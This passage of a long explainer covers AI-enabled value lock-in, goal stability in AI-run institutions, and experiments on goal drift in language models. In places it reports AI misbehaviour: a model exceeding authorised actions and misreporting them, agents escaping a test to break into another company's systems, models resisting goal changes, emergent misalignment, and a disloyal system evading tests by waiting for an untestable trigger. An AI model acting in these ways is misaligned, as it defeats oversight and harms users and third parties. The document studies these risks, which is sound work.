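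A ruler who didn't want to live forever might instead choose the values of whoever came next. Parents, churches and schools have always tried to shape the next generation's values, with mixed results. MacAskill expects that most new minds after AGI will be AI systems whose makers choose their preferences, and that people will probably be able to choose the preferences of their biological children too. A dictator could then govern people who sincerely approved of him, and wouldn't need to spy on them. Values could also become fixed without a dictator. If everyone in a tolerant democracy designed the next generation to share the moral views of the day, there might be nobody left to notice where those views were wrong. All of this depends on whether developers can give AI systems the values they intend.

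People might also edit their own minds. Today they can change their preferences only clumsily, for example by finding new friends, meditating or taking drugs. But a digital person's beliefs would consist of code or numerical weights, which someone who understood them well enough could alter precisely, and neuroscience might eventually allow something similar in living brains. A religious zealot could make himself so certain of his faith that no evidence would move him. To prove his loyalty to a party, an extremist could make it irrevocable. MacAskill thinks that ordinary people might also come under pressure to give themselves an unshakeable horror of views that their community rejects. Some of these edits would be self-protecting, because someone who chooses to want to obey a religious teacher, and to want to keep that desire, would have no motive to undo the change.

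Self-editing acts directly on people's values, whereas long life and copying only preserve whoever holds those values. MacAskill worries about self-editing mainly where the people who do it will also hold power for an extremely long time. But the same tools would make it easier for people to change their minds, or for an enemy to change their minds for them.

### Why immortality isn't enough

In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill stressed that an AGI could copy itself, move to new hardware and never age. Hanson replied in a 2022 review of the book, Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, that immortality doesn't make values stable. Firms, clubs, cities and nations are roughly immortal, yet their values often change greatly. Software is immortal too, but its values often change and it "consistently rots". He added that immortality doesn't put anyone in charge of the world. For example,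 bacteria compete, even though people thought until recently that individual bacteria were immortal.

Hanson's examples of firms and nations are poor evidence about an institution whose members never die, because people in firms and nations die or leave. His point that individual humans change their values during their lives is better evidence, because it applies directly to an uploaded dictator. His comparison with software is the most useful. An old program still does what it always did on the machine it was written for, but operating systems, file formats and users' needs change around it until somebody has to update it or give it up. A ruler with perfectly preserved values would similarly have to keep learning about a changing world, and what he learned might change what he wanted.

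Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, like Tomasik, think that an AGI's goals might be spread through its whole way of thinking, as human values seem to be. If so, new experiences might occasionally shift those goals. A system whose goals were cleanly separate from the rest of its thinking could learn without that risk, but Hanson says there are many good reasons to doubt that AGI will have such a structure.

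Of the scenarios in the book, Hanson also thought only Bostrom's came close to producing permanent rule, and he was sceptical of it. The routes in MacAskill's later essay don't require a sudden takeover by one AI system, but they still require something besides immortality to hold off competitors.

Immortality is only one of four conditions that *AGI and Lock-in* gives for values to stabilise by default. The others are technological maturity, a cheap and stable way to align AGI with any goal, and AI systems that are equally good at gaining power and resources whatever their final goals, so that competition doesn't favour some values over others. The paper calls this combination "not very unlikely". If the four were independent and each had a 50% chance, the chance of all four holding would be only about 6%. But AGI could help bring about several of them together, which would raise the odds.

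People who set out to lock in their values might manage without some of these conditions. They would still need protection from rebels and rivals, and minds that could learn for millions of years without changing their goals. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think their arguments about storing values and defending a dominant institution are solid. Because they can't identify and rule out every possible source of drift, they are less certain that AI systems would faithfully keep pursuing the stored values.

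## How could an institution run by AI keep its goals for millions of years?

Suppose the founders of a powerful institution want it to enforce a ban on weapons of mass destruction for a million years. They need to record the goal in a form that still makes sense when the world has changed, keep the record from decaying, and staff the institution with AI systems that act on it. *AGI and Lock-in* describes how they might do this. Much of the design relies on standard methods for making computers reliable. The hardest part is keeping the AI systems loyal to the goal while they learn about a changing world.

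### Storing a goal as a mind

A written document records very little of what its authors thought. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman give the example of the Bible. Its authors have influenced today's world more than people who lived before writing was invented, but nobody can ask them about a moral dilemma created by a new technology.

An institution could store a mind to rule on how its goal applies in unclear cases. If whole-brain emulation were available, the founders could preserve copies of themselves. Otherwise they could teach an AI system what they meant by the goal, discussing unusual cases with it at length, and leave it a large amount of data about themselves so that it could estimate what they would have thought about cases they never discussed. Whenever an unclear case arose, the institution would start a fresh copy of the stored mind, explain the situation and ask for a ruling.

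The founders could preserve many different goals in this way, such as keeping future decisions democratic, honouring a particular religion, or doing whatever a certain group of people would have wanted. A few goals couldn't be preserved, because they include an objection to locking values in or require ways of making decisions that can't stay stable for long.

### Protecting the record

Computer memory sometimes fails at random, and even a tiny failure rate adds up over a million years. The simplest protection is to keep several copies and trust the majority. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of being wrong, and one copy's errors have nothing to do with another's. A majority of three copies is wrong only if at least two of them are:

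3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

If each copy is independently wrong 1 time in 100, a majority of three is wrong about 3 times in 10,000. A majority of five is wrong about 1 time in 100,000, and each further pair of copies cuts the risk by another factor of about 30.

In reply to a reader, Finnveden estimated how much extra storage it would take to keep a petabyte of data (a million gigabytes) for a billion years with less than a 1% chance of any error. Finnveden assumed that ordinary computer memory has about 1.5 errors per 100 billion bits per day. At that rate, a single copy of a bit would have a 0.4% chance of lasting a billion years. Keeping three copies of each bit, checking them daily and correcting any that disagreed with the other two, would still leave something like a million errors in the petabyte. Keeping five copies would give about a 99.99% chance of no errors.

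To guard against earthquakes and human error, Finnveden imagined keeping the data at five sites. Even if each site had a 0.1% chance of losing its data on any given day, and staff took a day to restore it, there would be a 99.96% chance that at least one site always had the data. In total, this takes 25 times the original storage. That would be a heavy burden for everything the institution stored, but a small one for a few crucial files, such as the minds of its judges.

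More efficient error-correcting codes could reduce the extra storage further, but no code can recover the data on a hard drive that has lost its magnetism in an abandoned vault. Finnveden's calculation assumes a working civilisation that supplies electricity and replaces old hardware.

The institution must also compute reliably, because one mistake early in a long calculation can spoil everything after it. It can divide the calculation into steps, run each step on several machines, and pass on the most common answer. Each extra machine cuts the error rate of a step by a constant factor, so the number of machines needed per step grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. A calculation of w operations therefore needs computing proportional to w log w. Going from a billion operations to a billion billion would only double the number of machines per step. The machines that compare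 the answers can also fail, but the institution can arrange them so that few steps are affected at once.

These methods work on digital data, where each value comes from a fixed set and a corrupted value can be restored exactly. Almost all current AI systems run on digital hardware.

### Faults that every copy shares

Voting among copies corrects only the errors they make independently. If each copy has a 1% chance of making its own mistake, but there is also a 0.1% chance that something misleads all of them in the same way, the majority will be wrong at least 0.1% of the time, however many copies vote.

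| Copies voting | Wrong rulings per 100,000, separate errors only | Wrong rulings per 100,000, with the shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,099 |
| 3 | 30 | 130 |
| 5 | 1 | 101 |
| 7 | 0.03 | 100 |

After the first few copies, adding more hardly helps, because nearly all the remaining errors come from the shared fault.

Even a very rare shared fault matters over a million years, because the risk compounds. To have an even chance of lasting that long, the institution would again need a failure rate below about one in 14,000 per century, this time for shared faults alone. At one in 1,000 per century, its chance would be only about 5 in 100,000. For an even chance of lasting a trillion years, the rate would have to be below about one in 14 billion per century.

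The same event is less likely to damage copies of data that are far apart. A meteorite may destroy everything on one computer, but it won't damage a copy on another continent. It is harder to keep minds from making the same mistakes, because an argument that fools one is likely to fool its identical copies. The institution could use judges with different backgrounds, but the more they differ, the less certain it can be that they all hold the founders' goal.

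The institution would also struggle to show that the rate was low enough. To be 95% confident that it was below 7 in 100,000 per century, the institution would need to observe about 43,000 centuries without a failure. It could test AI systems over many simulated centuries in parallel, but only in situations that somebody had thought to simulate.

### An easier version of the alignment problem

The institution also needs aligned AI systems to carry out the judges' rulings. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman count a system as aligned if it competently pursues the institution's goal and its mistakes are accidents rather than attempts to undermine the institution. An institution with plenty of back-ups can recover from accidents, but a system trying to undermine it could look for a way to destroy them all at once.

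The paper argues that people could achieve lock-in by solving a simpler version of the alignment problem. AI of roughly human ability would be enough, so nobody would have to control AI much smarter than its supervisors.

The systems also wouldn't have to compete with unaligned AI, because a dominant institution could ban it. Today, a company that spent years studying the reasoning of each model before using it would fall behind its competitors. A dominant institution could accept the delay and choose a slower kind of AI that was easier to understand.

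The AI would not need exactly the same values as its founders. People who expect their values to change a little with every generation might prefer to hand over control once, to an AI system that mostly shares their current values. A system that enforced a weapons ban could misjudge borderline cases and still serve its purpose if it stopped every flagrant violation.

The second advantage depends on the order of events. A group has to become dominant before it can ban its competitors' AI, and it might need powerful AI to become dominant. If developers deploy AGI widely before they can align it, they may have no time left to work out how. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman accept this, and think that misaligned AI would then probably rule the world.

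It is consistent to worry about both lock-in and the failure of alignment, even though lock-in seems to require alignment to succeed. When a reader found this odd in the online discussion of *AGI and Lock-in*, the reply was that even people who expect disaster tend to agree that alignment is possible given enough time, but doubt that developers will have that time. This route to lock-in requires the world to get through the early years of AGI safely.

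### How correct reasoning can change a goal

People's goals change with hunger, age and social pressure. These tendencies probably helped our ancestors survive, and developers who understood how training forms an AI system's goals might be able to build one without them. But people also change their minds when they learn a new fact or hear a new argument, and an AI system that couldn't do so would be of little use in a changing world.

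Error correction ensures that a computer stores the right data and follows its program, but it doesn't prevent a new argument from changing the system's goal. The system can process the argument exactly as programmed and end up with a different goal, in which case there is no error to correct. If five copies processed the same argument, they would all adopt the new goal, so a vote among them wouldn't restore the old one.

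Hanson doubted that an AGI's goals would be separate from the rest of its thinking. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) adds that one rigid goal can't determine all of a system's decisions and still leave it flexible enough to handle an unpredictable environment. Evolved creatures show that general intelligence can work without a separate goal, but they don't show that it must work this way. The objection is also less damaging to the design than it seems, because Finnveden had mostly assumed the goal would not be separate, as he said in the online discussion. He thought most of the precautions against drift would be unnecessary if the goal were stored in its own file.

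He may have been too optimistic about that, because even a perfectly preserved file is written in concepts that the system may later replace. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this an ontological crisis, where an "ontology" is an agent's model of what the world contains. Its example is a machine whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, with temperature defined by the movement of atoms. If the machine switches from classical to quantum physics, its new model may not contain atoms, and it is then unclear what the machine should try to achieve.

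De Blanc tested a way to translate goals from an old model of the world to a new one. A simulated agent's old model was a corridor with four positions, and its goal was to stand at the right-hand end. It could sense only whether it was at the left end, the right end or somewhere between. In its new model, the corridor had five positions. De Blanc's program looked for the translation that let each model best predict the movements and sensations described by the other. It matched the right-hand ends of the two corridors, as a person would. The new corridor's middle position had no counterpart in the old one, and the program divided it about equally between the old corridor's two inner positions.

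The result is less reassuring for a slightly different goal. Suppose the agent had wanted to stand in the third position from the left, which in the old corridor was also the position next to the right-hand end. In the new corridor these are two separate positions. De Blanc's translation would give full value to the position next to the right-hand end and about half value to the third from the left. The original goal doesn't settle whether its author wanted this.

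De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc, and it needs too much computation for large models. He considered defining goals in terms of the agent's own sensations, which keep their meaning when its model changes. He rejected this because people want agents to change the world, and an agent with such goals might learn to manipulate its sensations instead.

An institution that lasted for a million years would face harder cases. If its goal were to preserve democracy, it would have to decide how many votes to give a citizen who had made a thousand copies of himself. A stored mind could answer more sensibly than a formula, because it would know why the founders valued democracy. But the founders might never have had a view on copied citizens, in which case the stored mind would be making a new decision on their behalf.

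### Resets, judges and supervisors

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest several ways to limit drift even if individual AI systems sometimes change their goals. The simplest, which Shulman had already proposed for emulations, is to regularly reset each system to a saved state that the institution has tested. Suppose a system has a one in a million chance of drifting on any given day. If it ran for 10,000 years without resets, it would have about a 97% chance of drifting. If the institution reset it every morning, the chance that it had drifted by any given evening would stay at one in a million, and the next reset would undo the change. But a reset also restores any flaw in the saved state and erases whatever the system has learned since.

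An AI doing routine work can forget what it has learned with little harm, but one working as a research engineer may need months of accumulated knowledge. The paper suggests letting such systems keep learning, while copies that have spent much less time on the subject approve each new idea or design. These supervisors might not understand every detail, but they could still block anything that looked catastrophic.

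For a complicated goal, the paper also leans towards having a few central judges interpret the goal and designing the other systems to do what the judges want. Checking that a system intends to follow a judge seems easier than checking that it shares an elaborate set of values, and a system that was unsure could ask a judge. The judges would have to settle their disagreements before issuing a ruling, so that the institution didn't depend on a single mind.

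A newly started AI judge would not have been changed by the institution's history, but it would need to learn some of that history before ruling, and the way others explained the case could influence its decision. The institution could start many copies of the judge and give them the same facts and arguments in different orders. If their rulings depended on the order, something other than the founders' goal would be affecting the result.

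The institution could also describe a ruling to a copy that hadn't heard the arguments for it, and treat a horrified reaction as a sign of drift. It would be hard to decide how much weight to give such reactions, because almost any good decision can sound terrible in a summary that leaves out something important. Taking every objection seriously would prevent the institution's judges from ever learning anything surprising, while ignoring most objections could let slow drift go unnoticed.

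The institution could also test systems in simulated crises. The testers would be at least as capable as the system being tested, so they could usually spot anything that might reveal that the crisis wasn't real. However, a system could recognise some inputs that testers couldn't produce, such as the prime factors of certain very large numbers. A disloyal system could behave well until it saw such an input. The institution could supervise systems whenever something that unusual appeared, and try to read their reasoning directly.

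It is currently difficult to understand how an AI system reasons. A team at OpenAI worked out how a small part of a neural network functioned, but this took a great deal of effort, and people couldn't study every part of a large network so closely. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think that many copies of an AGI might be able to. They think it more likely than not that an institution willing to devote resources to transparency could eventually build AGI that its supervisors understood well.

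### The price of never changing

These precautions are least effective against an argument that persuades everyone. A reader in the discussion of *AGI and Lock-in* imagined a civilisation devoted to producing as much pleasure as possible. One of its AI systems finds an apparently convincing argument that a new design would produce twice as much pleasure from the same resources. But the argument exploits a flaw in reasoning that all the AI systems share, and the design produces something other than pleasure.

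Finnveden replied that the civilisation could repeat its reasoning under many conditions and have many people and AI systems review the argument. He guessed that competent civilisations that cared about being right would probably succeed, at least on questions with a clear right answer. But he agreed that the reliability of their thinking was an open question.

An institution that cared more about staying the same could refuse to consider such arguments. It could choose a safe but imperfect answer to any dilemma, and use simple AI systems to recognise dangerous arguments and keep them away from everyone else. If that wasn't enough, it could stop all philosophical inquiry. The most extreme step would be to halt technological and social change as well, so that no case arose that the founders hadn't considered.

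Finnveden described a less extreme arrangement in which most AI systems did narrow jobs, a few worked on technology, and none did anything resembling ethics, though he added that it seemed like a bad idea. The reader doubted that it would work, because using a new technology safely often requires answering philosophical questions first.

An institution that stopped philosophy would keep any moral mistakes its founders had made. If it also stopped technology too early, it might never leave the Earth and so be destroyed when the Sun expanded. The reader argued that the harm from lock-in matters more than whether it is technically feasible, for example if the only method that worked lost 99% of the potential value of the universe.

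Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think, though, that reflection might always lead to the same values. If so, an institution could keep different values forever only by stopping philosophical reflection.

Repeatedly resetting human minds, or putting copies of them through staged crises, would raise severe ethical problems, and AI systems might have interests that matter too. The paper suggests that developers could perhaps design systems that such treatment wouldn't harm. It adds that unscrupulous founders might go ahead regardless, so lock-in is a danger even if the ethical problem is never solved.

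Founders could choose a less rigid design. In *Metagoals Endowing*, Goertzel (2024) distinguishes between an AGI that keeps its top-level goals while it rewrites itself and one that follows "moderated goal evolution", in which the goals also change, but with restraint. An institution could similarly fix its rules for making decisions and let its citizens or judges revise everything else. The more it let them revise, the less influence its founders would have over the result.

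### How confident are they?

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are less confident in the precautions against drift than in the storage. But they know of no specific, credible objection to complete stability, and they think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal drift it wanted to.

Little other research addresses this point. In a note added in September 2024 to the online essay *The alignment stability problem*, the writer reported finding no other work on keeping goals stable in AI systems that, like people, have many interacting values. The writer expected no progress until superintelligent AI could help, and thought developers were more likely to build AGI that follows instructions, which would let people notice and correct changes in its goals. An institution run by such an AI would again depend on people, who might disagree or change their minds.

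They are more confident about a civilisation that stays on Earth because it could stagnate. A civilisation that lasted for a trillion years would have to travel into space, which requires better technology than we have now. It could make that progress first and stagnate afterwards, but until then it would have to keep its goals unchanged without the protection of stagnation.

They also mention the risk of unpredictable physical events, since the universe is only about 13 billion years old and people have studied it scientifically for only a few centuries. Encounters with aliens seem to them the most likely cause of failure. Leaving aliens aside, they put the probability that a trillion-year society is feasible at 20% or more, a lower bound that they believe the arguments support fairly robustly. This figure is a judgement rather than a calculation, since nobody has measured how often shared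 faults would occur in the kind of AI they describe.

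## How stable are the goals of actual AI systems?

An institution that wanted its AI systems to stay loyal for a million years would need systems that have a goal and keep it. According to a well-known theoretical argument, any sufficiently capable system with a goal would try to keep that goal without being told to. The evidence from experiments on language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, is more mixed, partly because it isn't clear that these models have goals in the sense the theory assumes.

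### Why an agent would guard its goal

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that an AI system with almost any goal would try to stop that goal from changing. An agent judges every option by the goal it has at the time, and changing the goal is one of the options. Suppose a machine's goal is to plant trees. It expects to plant a million if it keeps that goal, and a thousand if its owner reprograms it to build car parks. The reprogrammed machine would be satisfied with its car parks, but the present machine counts only trees, so it has a reason to prevent the reprogramming. If U is what the agent values now, U′ is the proposed replacement and E stands for the expected amount, the agent compares

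E[U | keep U] with E[U | switch to U′]

and measures both futures by U. Bostrom later named this tendency goal-content integrity. He listed it, along with self-preservation and acquiring resources, among the things that would be useful to an agent almost regardless of what it ultimately wanted. He also allowed exceptions. An agent might gain by changing its goal if others could inspect it and would cooperate only with agents whose goals they trusted.

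The argument assumes that the system's goal concerns the state of the world after the change. A system that aims only to follow its operator's current instructions has no reason to object when the operator changes them. The argument also assumes that the system can predict the change, understand its effects and find some way to prevent it. Finally, the goal has to guide what the system does across different situations, because an agent that values trees in one conversation and car parks in the next has no settled U to protect.

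Even if all these conditions hold, they give the agent a motive to protect its goal but not the ability to do so. A man determined to keep his religious faith may avoid sceptical books and still lose it after an illness in the family. Omohundro's argument is strongest for changes that somebody proposes openly, and applies much less to drift through ordinary learning, which worries Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman most.

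### Do language models have a settled goal?

A language model is a network with billions of numerical weights. Developers first adjust the weights so that the network predicts large amounts of text, then train it further to give answers that people rate as helpful and safe. This training leaves dispositions spread throughout the weights, and no line of code specifies a goal. A company that uses the model usually adds its own goal in the system prompt, a set of written instructions that the model receives before anything else.

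The best evidence that these dispositions add up to something like a goal comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property, and asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of them. If a model's choices are consistent enough, researchers can give each outcome a number, its utility, that predicts the choices. In the version that Mazeika and colleagues used, the probability that a model prefers x to y is

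P(x over y) = Φ( (μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²) )

where μ is an outcome's average utility, σ is how much that utility varies from one answer to the next, and Φ converts the result into a probability. Two outcomes with equal average utilities give 50%, and the figure approaches 100% as the gap grows.

The clearest sign of inconsistency is a cycle, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A model that chose at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes. In the largest models Mazeika and colleagues tested, the rate was below 1%. Larger models were also more decisive, and gave more consistent answers when the researchers presented the same choice differently. If this trend continues, future systems will come closer to having the settled goal that Omohundro's argument depends on.

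Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, doubt that a single ranking explains a language model's choices. They tested seven open-weight models. Two tasks had right answers (which of two cities has more people, and which of two isotopes has the longer half-life). The others were matters of judgement (which of two jokes is funnier, and which of two people a runaway car should hit). OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. In nearly every combination of model and task, the inconsistencies were too large to be explained by any single ranking with the same kind of random noise added to every item. A mixture of several rankings, each consistent in itself, often predicted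 the models' choices better. Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model is like a parliament, because it learned from millions of people with incompatible values.

The evidence that the models are inconsistent is stronger than the evidence that they contain a parliament of value systems. Four of the seven models seemed to have two or more rankings of cities by population, and since that question has only one right answer, the extra rankings can't be value systems. The formula that Mazeika and colleagues used also lets some outcomes be noisier than others, so it could produce some of the patterns that the test rejects, though not a real cycle like the one about the athlete. The models tested were also fairly small, whereas the claim about coherence concerns the largest ones. Gemma 4 31B, one of the bigger models in the test, needed only one ranking for the car dilemmas but about three for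 jokes.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, questioned whether the cultural values that surveys find in language models are stable properties of the models rather than products of the survey's design. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked models to estimate what a person would pay for various items. Someone who would pay £30 for one item and £20 for another should be indifferent between the first item and the second plus £10. The models' estimates did not meet this condition. They were estimates of somebody else's preferences, so they are weak evidence about a model's own goals. But they matter for the idea of storing a mind that would work out what an institution's founders would have wanted, because that mind would have to make the same kind of estimate.

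Preferences might also be coherent without driving behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the choice experiment with seven models and found consistent rankings, which correctly predicted about 94% of choices not used to build them. They then asked each model to write essays, grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations for a competition, and told it that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won. Sometimes the model had ranked that outcome high, and sometimes low. Judges who didn't know which outcome an entry was written for preferred the work done for the high-ranked one 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

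The models might have ignored the prize because they treated the competition as fictional. However, when the prompt promised a harmful outcome, the judges preferred the resulting work to work done with no outcome attached only 40.5% of the time. When the prompt said that good performance was essential, the judges preferred the resulting work 76.8% of the time. So the models responded to the prompt, but not to their own rankings. Zhou and Ackerman cite another study in which models' preferences did predict their advice about donations and which requests they refused. A preference may therefore affect what a model recommends without affecting how hard it works.

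Researchers have found that some models resist changes to their values, even though a model has no evident reason to protect a preference ranking that doesn't lead it to act.

### Three kinds of stability

Whether an AI system "keeps its goal" can mean three different things:

- Stability within a long task means that a system given a goal still pursues it after thousands of steps, in spite of distractions and pressure.
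- Stability under retraining means that a system's goals survive further training, for example to teach it a new skill.
- Stability across successor models means that when developers replace a system with a better one, the new system has the same goals.

Any AI-run institution needs each system's goals to stay stable during a task, but only until that system is reset. It might not need goals that stay stable under retraining, because a model's weights are a file that doesn't change unless somebody changes it. The institution could test one model thoroughly, freeze it and use it for as long as it had working computers. But a frozen model can learn only from what people or other systems put in its prompt, which may not be enough for it to work as a research engineer. The institution would also have to stop anyone from retraining the model without permission.

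Until the institution stops improving its AI, it matters whether each system's goals carry over to its successor. A civilisation that meant to leave the Earth would take longer to reach that point. The first AGI is unlikely to be good enough to keep, so even an institution that planned to freeze its systems would have to go through some replacements first.

### Within a long task

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured goal drift by making language models manage investments at a fictional firm. The system prompt told each model either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Over 30 simulated quarters, the model received emails from unhappy stakeholders and news about more successful competitors, all pushing it towards the other goal, but no message directly told it to change goals. The drift score measured how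 far the share of money invested in line with the model's goal fell below the share in a run without this pressure, so a fall from 80% to 60% gave a score of 0.2.

All four models drifted when the prompt only stated the goal. The scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for models told to maximise profits and from 0.25 to 0.37 for those told to minimise emissions. Adding a few sentences that called the goal their "one and only goal" greatly reduced the drift. The messages worked best when they appealed to values that developers train into models. An email arguing that higher profits would help pension funds worked better than a blunt demand.

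In a harder test, models were told to pursue profits for a while to reach a target, and then return to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, drifted substantially after only 16 quarters of pursuing profits. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by contrast, never put new money into the wrong stocks in 240 runs, even after more than 90,000 tokens (words or parts of words), about as much text as a novel. It sometimes failed to sell a few of the stocks it had bought earlier, though, and models were generally worse at undoing old decisions than at making the right new ones.

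Even 240 runs without a failure show only that the failure rate is probably below about 1.2% per run. At a rate of 1%, an institution running such a task daily would expect three or four failures a year.

To find out why models drifted, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit-seeking phase with one long message of repeated text. Drift mostly fell, so distance from the original instructions wasn't the main cause. When they instead replaced the model's own earlier replies with random strings, drift increased with the number of these replies. This suggests that models tend to copy their own earlier behaviour. The researchers call this result suggestive, because most of the correlations weren't statistically significant. The experiment also used a single environment with two opposed goals, both set by the prompt.

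*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with a more explicit prompt and newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba. The newer models all held to the profit goal for 30 quarters with almost no drift. GPT-4o mini still drifted with the same prompt, so the newer models are a real improvement.

The newer models did worse when they took over from a weaker one. Menon and colleagues gave them the record of a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted from its goal, and let them continue it for ten quarters. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash kept drifting. Versions that reasoned at length before acting generally recognised the right goal, but some still struggled to return to it. Only OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini recovered consistently, and only GPT-5.1 did so in a harder version of the test.

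This is a problem for a plan that relies on resetting systems. A fresh copy starts with the original goal, but if it has to read its predecessor's records to do the job, it may repeat the predecessor's mistakes. An institution could have a third system check the records first, though that system might also pick up the mistakes by reading them.

The effect depended on the task. In a simulated emergency room, where the prompt told models to treat insured patients first, most models recovered from a bad start. The researchers think this may be because sorting a queue is simpler than managing investments.

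The emergency room test also shows that drift isn't always a fault in the model. The competing goal was to treat the sickest patients first, so a model that drifted might have been following values from its training. In another test, the researchers rewrote the system prompt halfway through, and Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to adopt the new goal. The study counts this as a failure, but founders who wanted nobody to be able to change their goal would see it as a success, though a model that keeps its old goal out of habit would be as likely to preserve a mistake.

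*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) studied conflicts between instructions and trained values in three AI coding agents. Each agent received a series of twelve requests and a rule that favoured one value over another, such as speed over security, while comments in the code argued against the rule. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini at first followed an instruction to skip a security check, but by the ninth request it was breaking that instruction in all ten runs. When the rule favoured security and the comments favoured speed, it almost never broke the rule. Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 showed a similar bias towards privacy and security in two of the three value conflicts, while xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 gave up privacy under pressure. The code was simple and the rules were designed to force a choice between two options, so these rates may not carry over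 to ordinary work.

In at least some of these models, trained values overrode written instructions when the two conflicted. Founders whose goal conflicted with those values would have to change the values through training rather than rely on a system prompt.

### After further training

Training can change much more than developers intend. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that they had fine-tuned GPT-4o, giving the finished model some additional training, on examples of code with security flaws. The model then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to programming, for example by recommending violence to someone who wanted money quickly and arguing that humans should be wiped out. They called this emergent misalignment. It didn't appear when they trained models on secure code, or on the same kind of insecure code presented as teaching material, as *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes.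 This suggests that the model learned from the apparent purpose of the code as well as from the code itself.

Other researchers have since produced the effect with bad medical or financial advice, with training that rewards cheating on harmless tasks, and even with data in which no single example is objectionable. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, trained models on answers to chemistry questions that people had posted online. The answers that readers had voted down most made models behave worse in general, and the answers voted up most did so to a lesser extent. This implies that even ordinary retraining might shift a model's values, but the evidence is mixed. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained models on the same questions with either good or bad answers, and found almost no effect from the good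 ones.

It is still unclear why this happens, and the explanations have different implications for lock-in. One explanation is that the model has learned from human writing what a malicious character is like, and training on one kind of bad behaviour strengthens the whole character. If so, a model's values are linked, and an institution couldn't safely change one part of a system's behaviour without testing the rest. Zhang and colleagues cite work that found models learn to be broadly bad more easily than to be bad in only one area. They tried different training schedules in search of a narrower result but didn't find one.

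*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) defends another explanation, that narrow fine-tuning erodes the earlier training that made the model safe, so some of the old behaviour returns. Zhang and colleagues found a modest correlation, averaging about 0.3, between how badly a retrained model answered a question and how badly it had answered before any safety training. If erosion is the main cause, values that developers add at the end of training would be fragile, and founders might do better to build their goal into the text that the model learns from at the start. Zhang and colleagues mention a study in which material about AI in this early text continued to influence models after later training.

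The size of the effect is hard to compare across studies because most use a few dozen questions or fewer and have another language model judge the answers. The results depend on the judge and on how bad an answer must be to count. A model that has only become worse at its job can also look misaligned. To correct for this, Domingues and colleagues tested eight models on 3,202 questions covering eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery, and also measured the models' general ability. Models with nearly the same overall score could behave badly in quite different ways, so an institution that tracked a single loyalty score could miss a serious change.

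Methods for preventing emergent misalignment reduce it but do not eliminate it. Some only hide it, so that a model passes standard tests but misbehaves when something in its instructions resembles the original training. A founder who retrained loyal systems to teach them new skills would currently have no reliable way to rule out this hidden misalignment.

Outsiders who steal a model can also change it cheaply by fine-tuning it, which supports Tomasik's point that a computer's goals are easier to edit than a person's. But the institution could use the same method to restore a system's goals if they had drifted, as long as the people or systems in charge of training were still loyal.

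### From one model to the next

There is little controlled research on whether successor models inherit goals. The clearest case comes from industry. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the new model tended to go beyond what users had authorised without checking with them, and sometimes misreported what it had done. According to Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, which relays a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than GPT-6 Astra on tests of whether a model does what people want.

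The new model had improved in other ways. It was better at finishing long tasks without help and less prone to what OpenAI calls "model laziness", or giving up before a task is done. Jain said that it was hard to make a model persist through obstacles and also stay within its limits. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that OpenAI will investigate why the model got worse. Training it to persist may have made it less likely to stay within its limits, but OpenAI hasn't confirmed this, and the news reports give no test scores.

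The case shows that even a developer who wants to keep a property can lose it between one version of a model and the next. OpenAI made both versions and was testing for the behaviour. But it also noticed the problem and withheld the model. An institution could protect its goal in the same way, by keeping its current system until a successor passed every test. A dominant institution could do this more easily than OpenAI, which has competitors. The method works only if the tests are good enough to detect the change, and a model that misreports its own actions makes testing harder.

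GPT-6.1 Astra's fault was also different from the drift in the investment experiments. A model that uses unauthorised tools to finish a task is still pursuing the task, but no longer keeps to the limits on how it may do so. Digital Trends describes a more serious example, in which OpenAI's agents escaped a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face while trying to complete their assignment. An institution would have to preserve its limits as well as its aims. If its founders wanted AI systems to enforce a weapons ban without spying on innocent people, systems that enforced the ban but disregarded the limit on spying would not be doing what the founders wanted.

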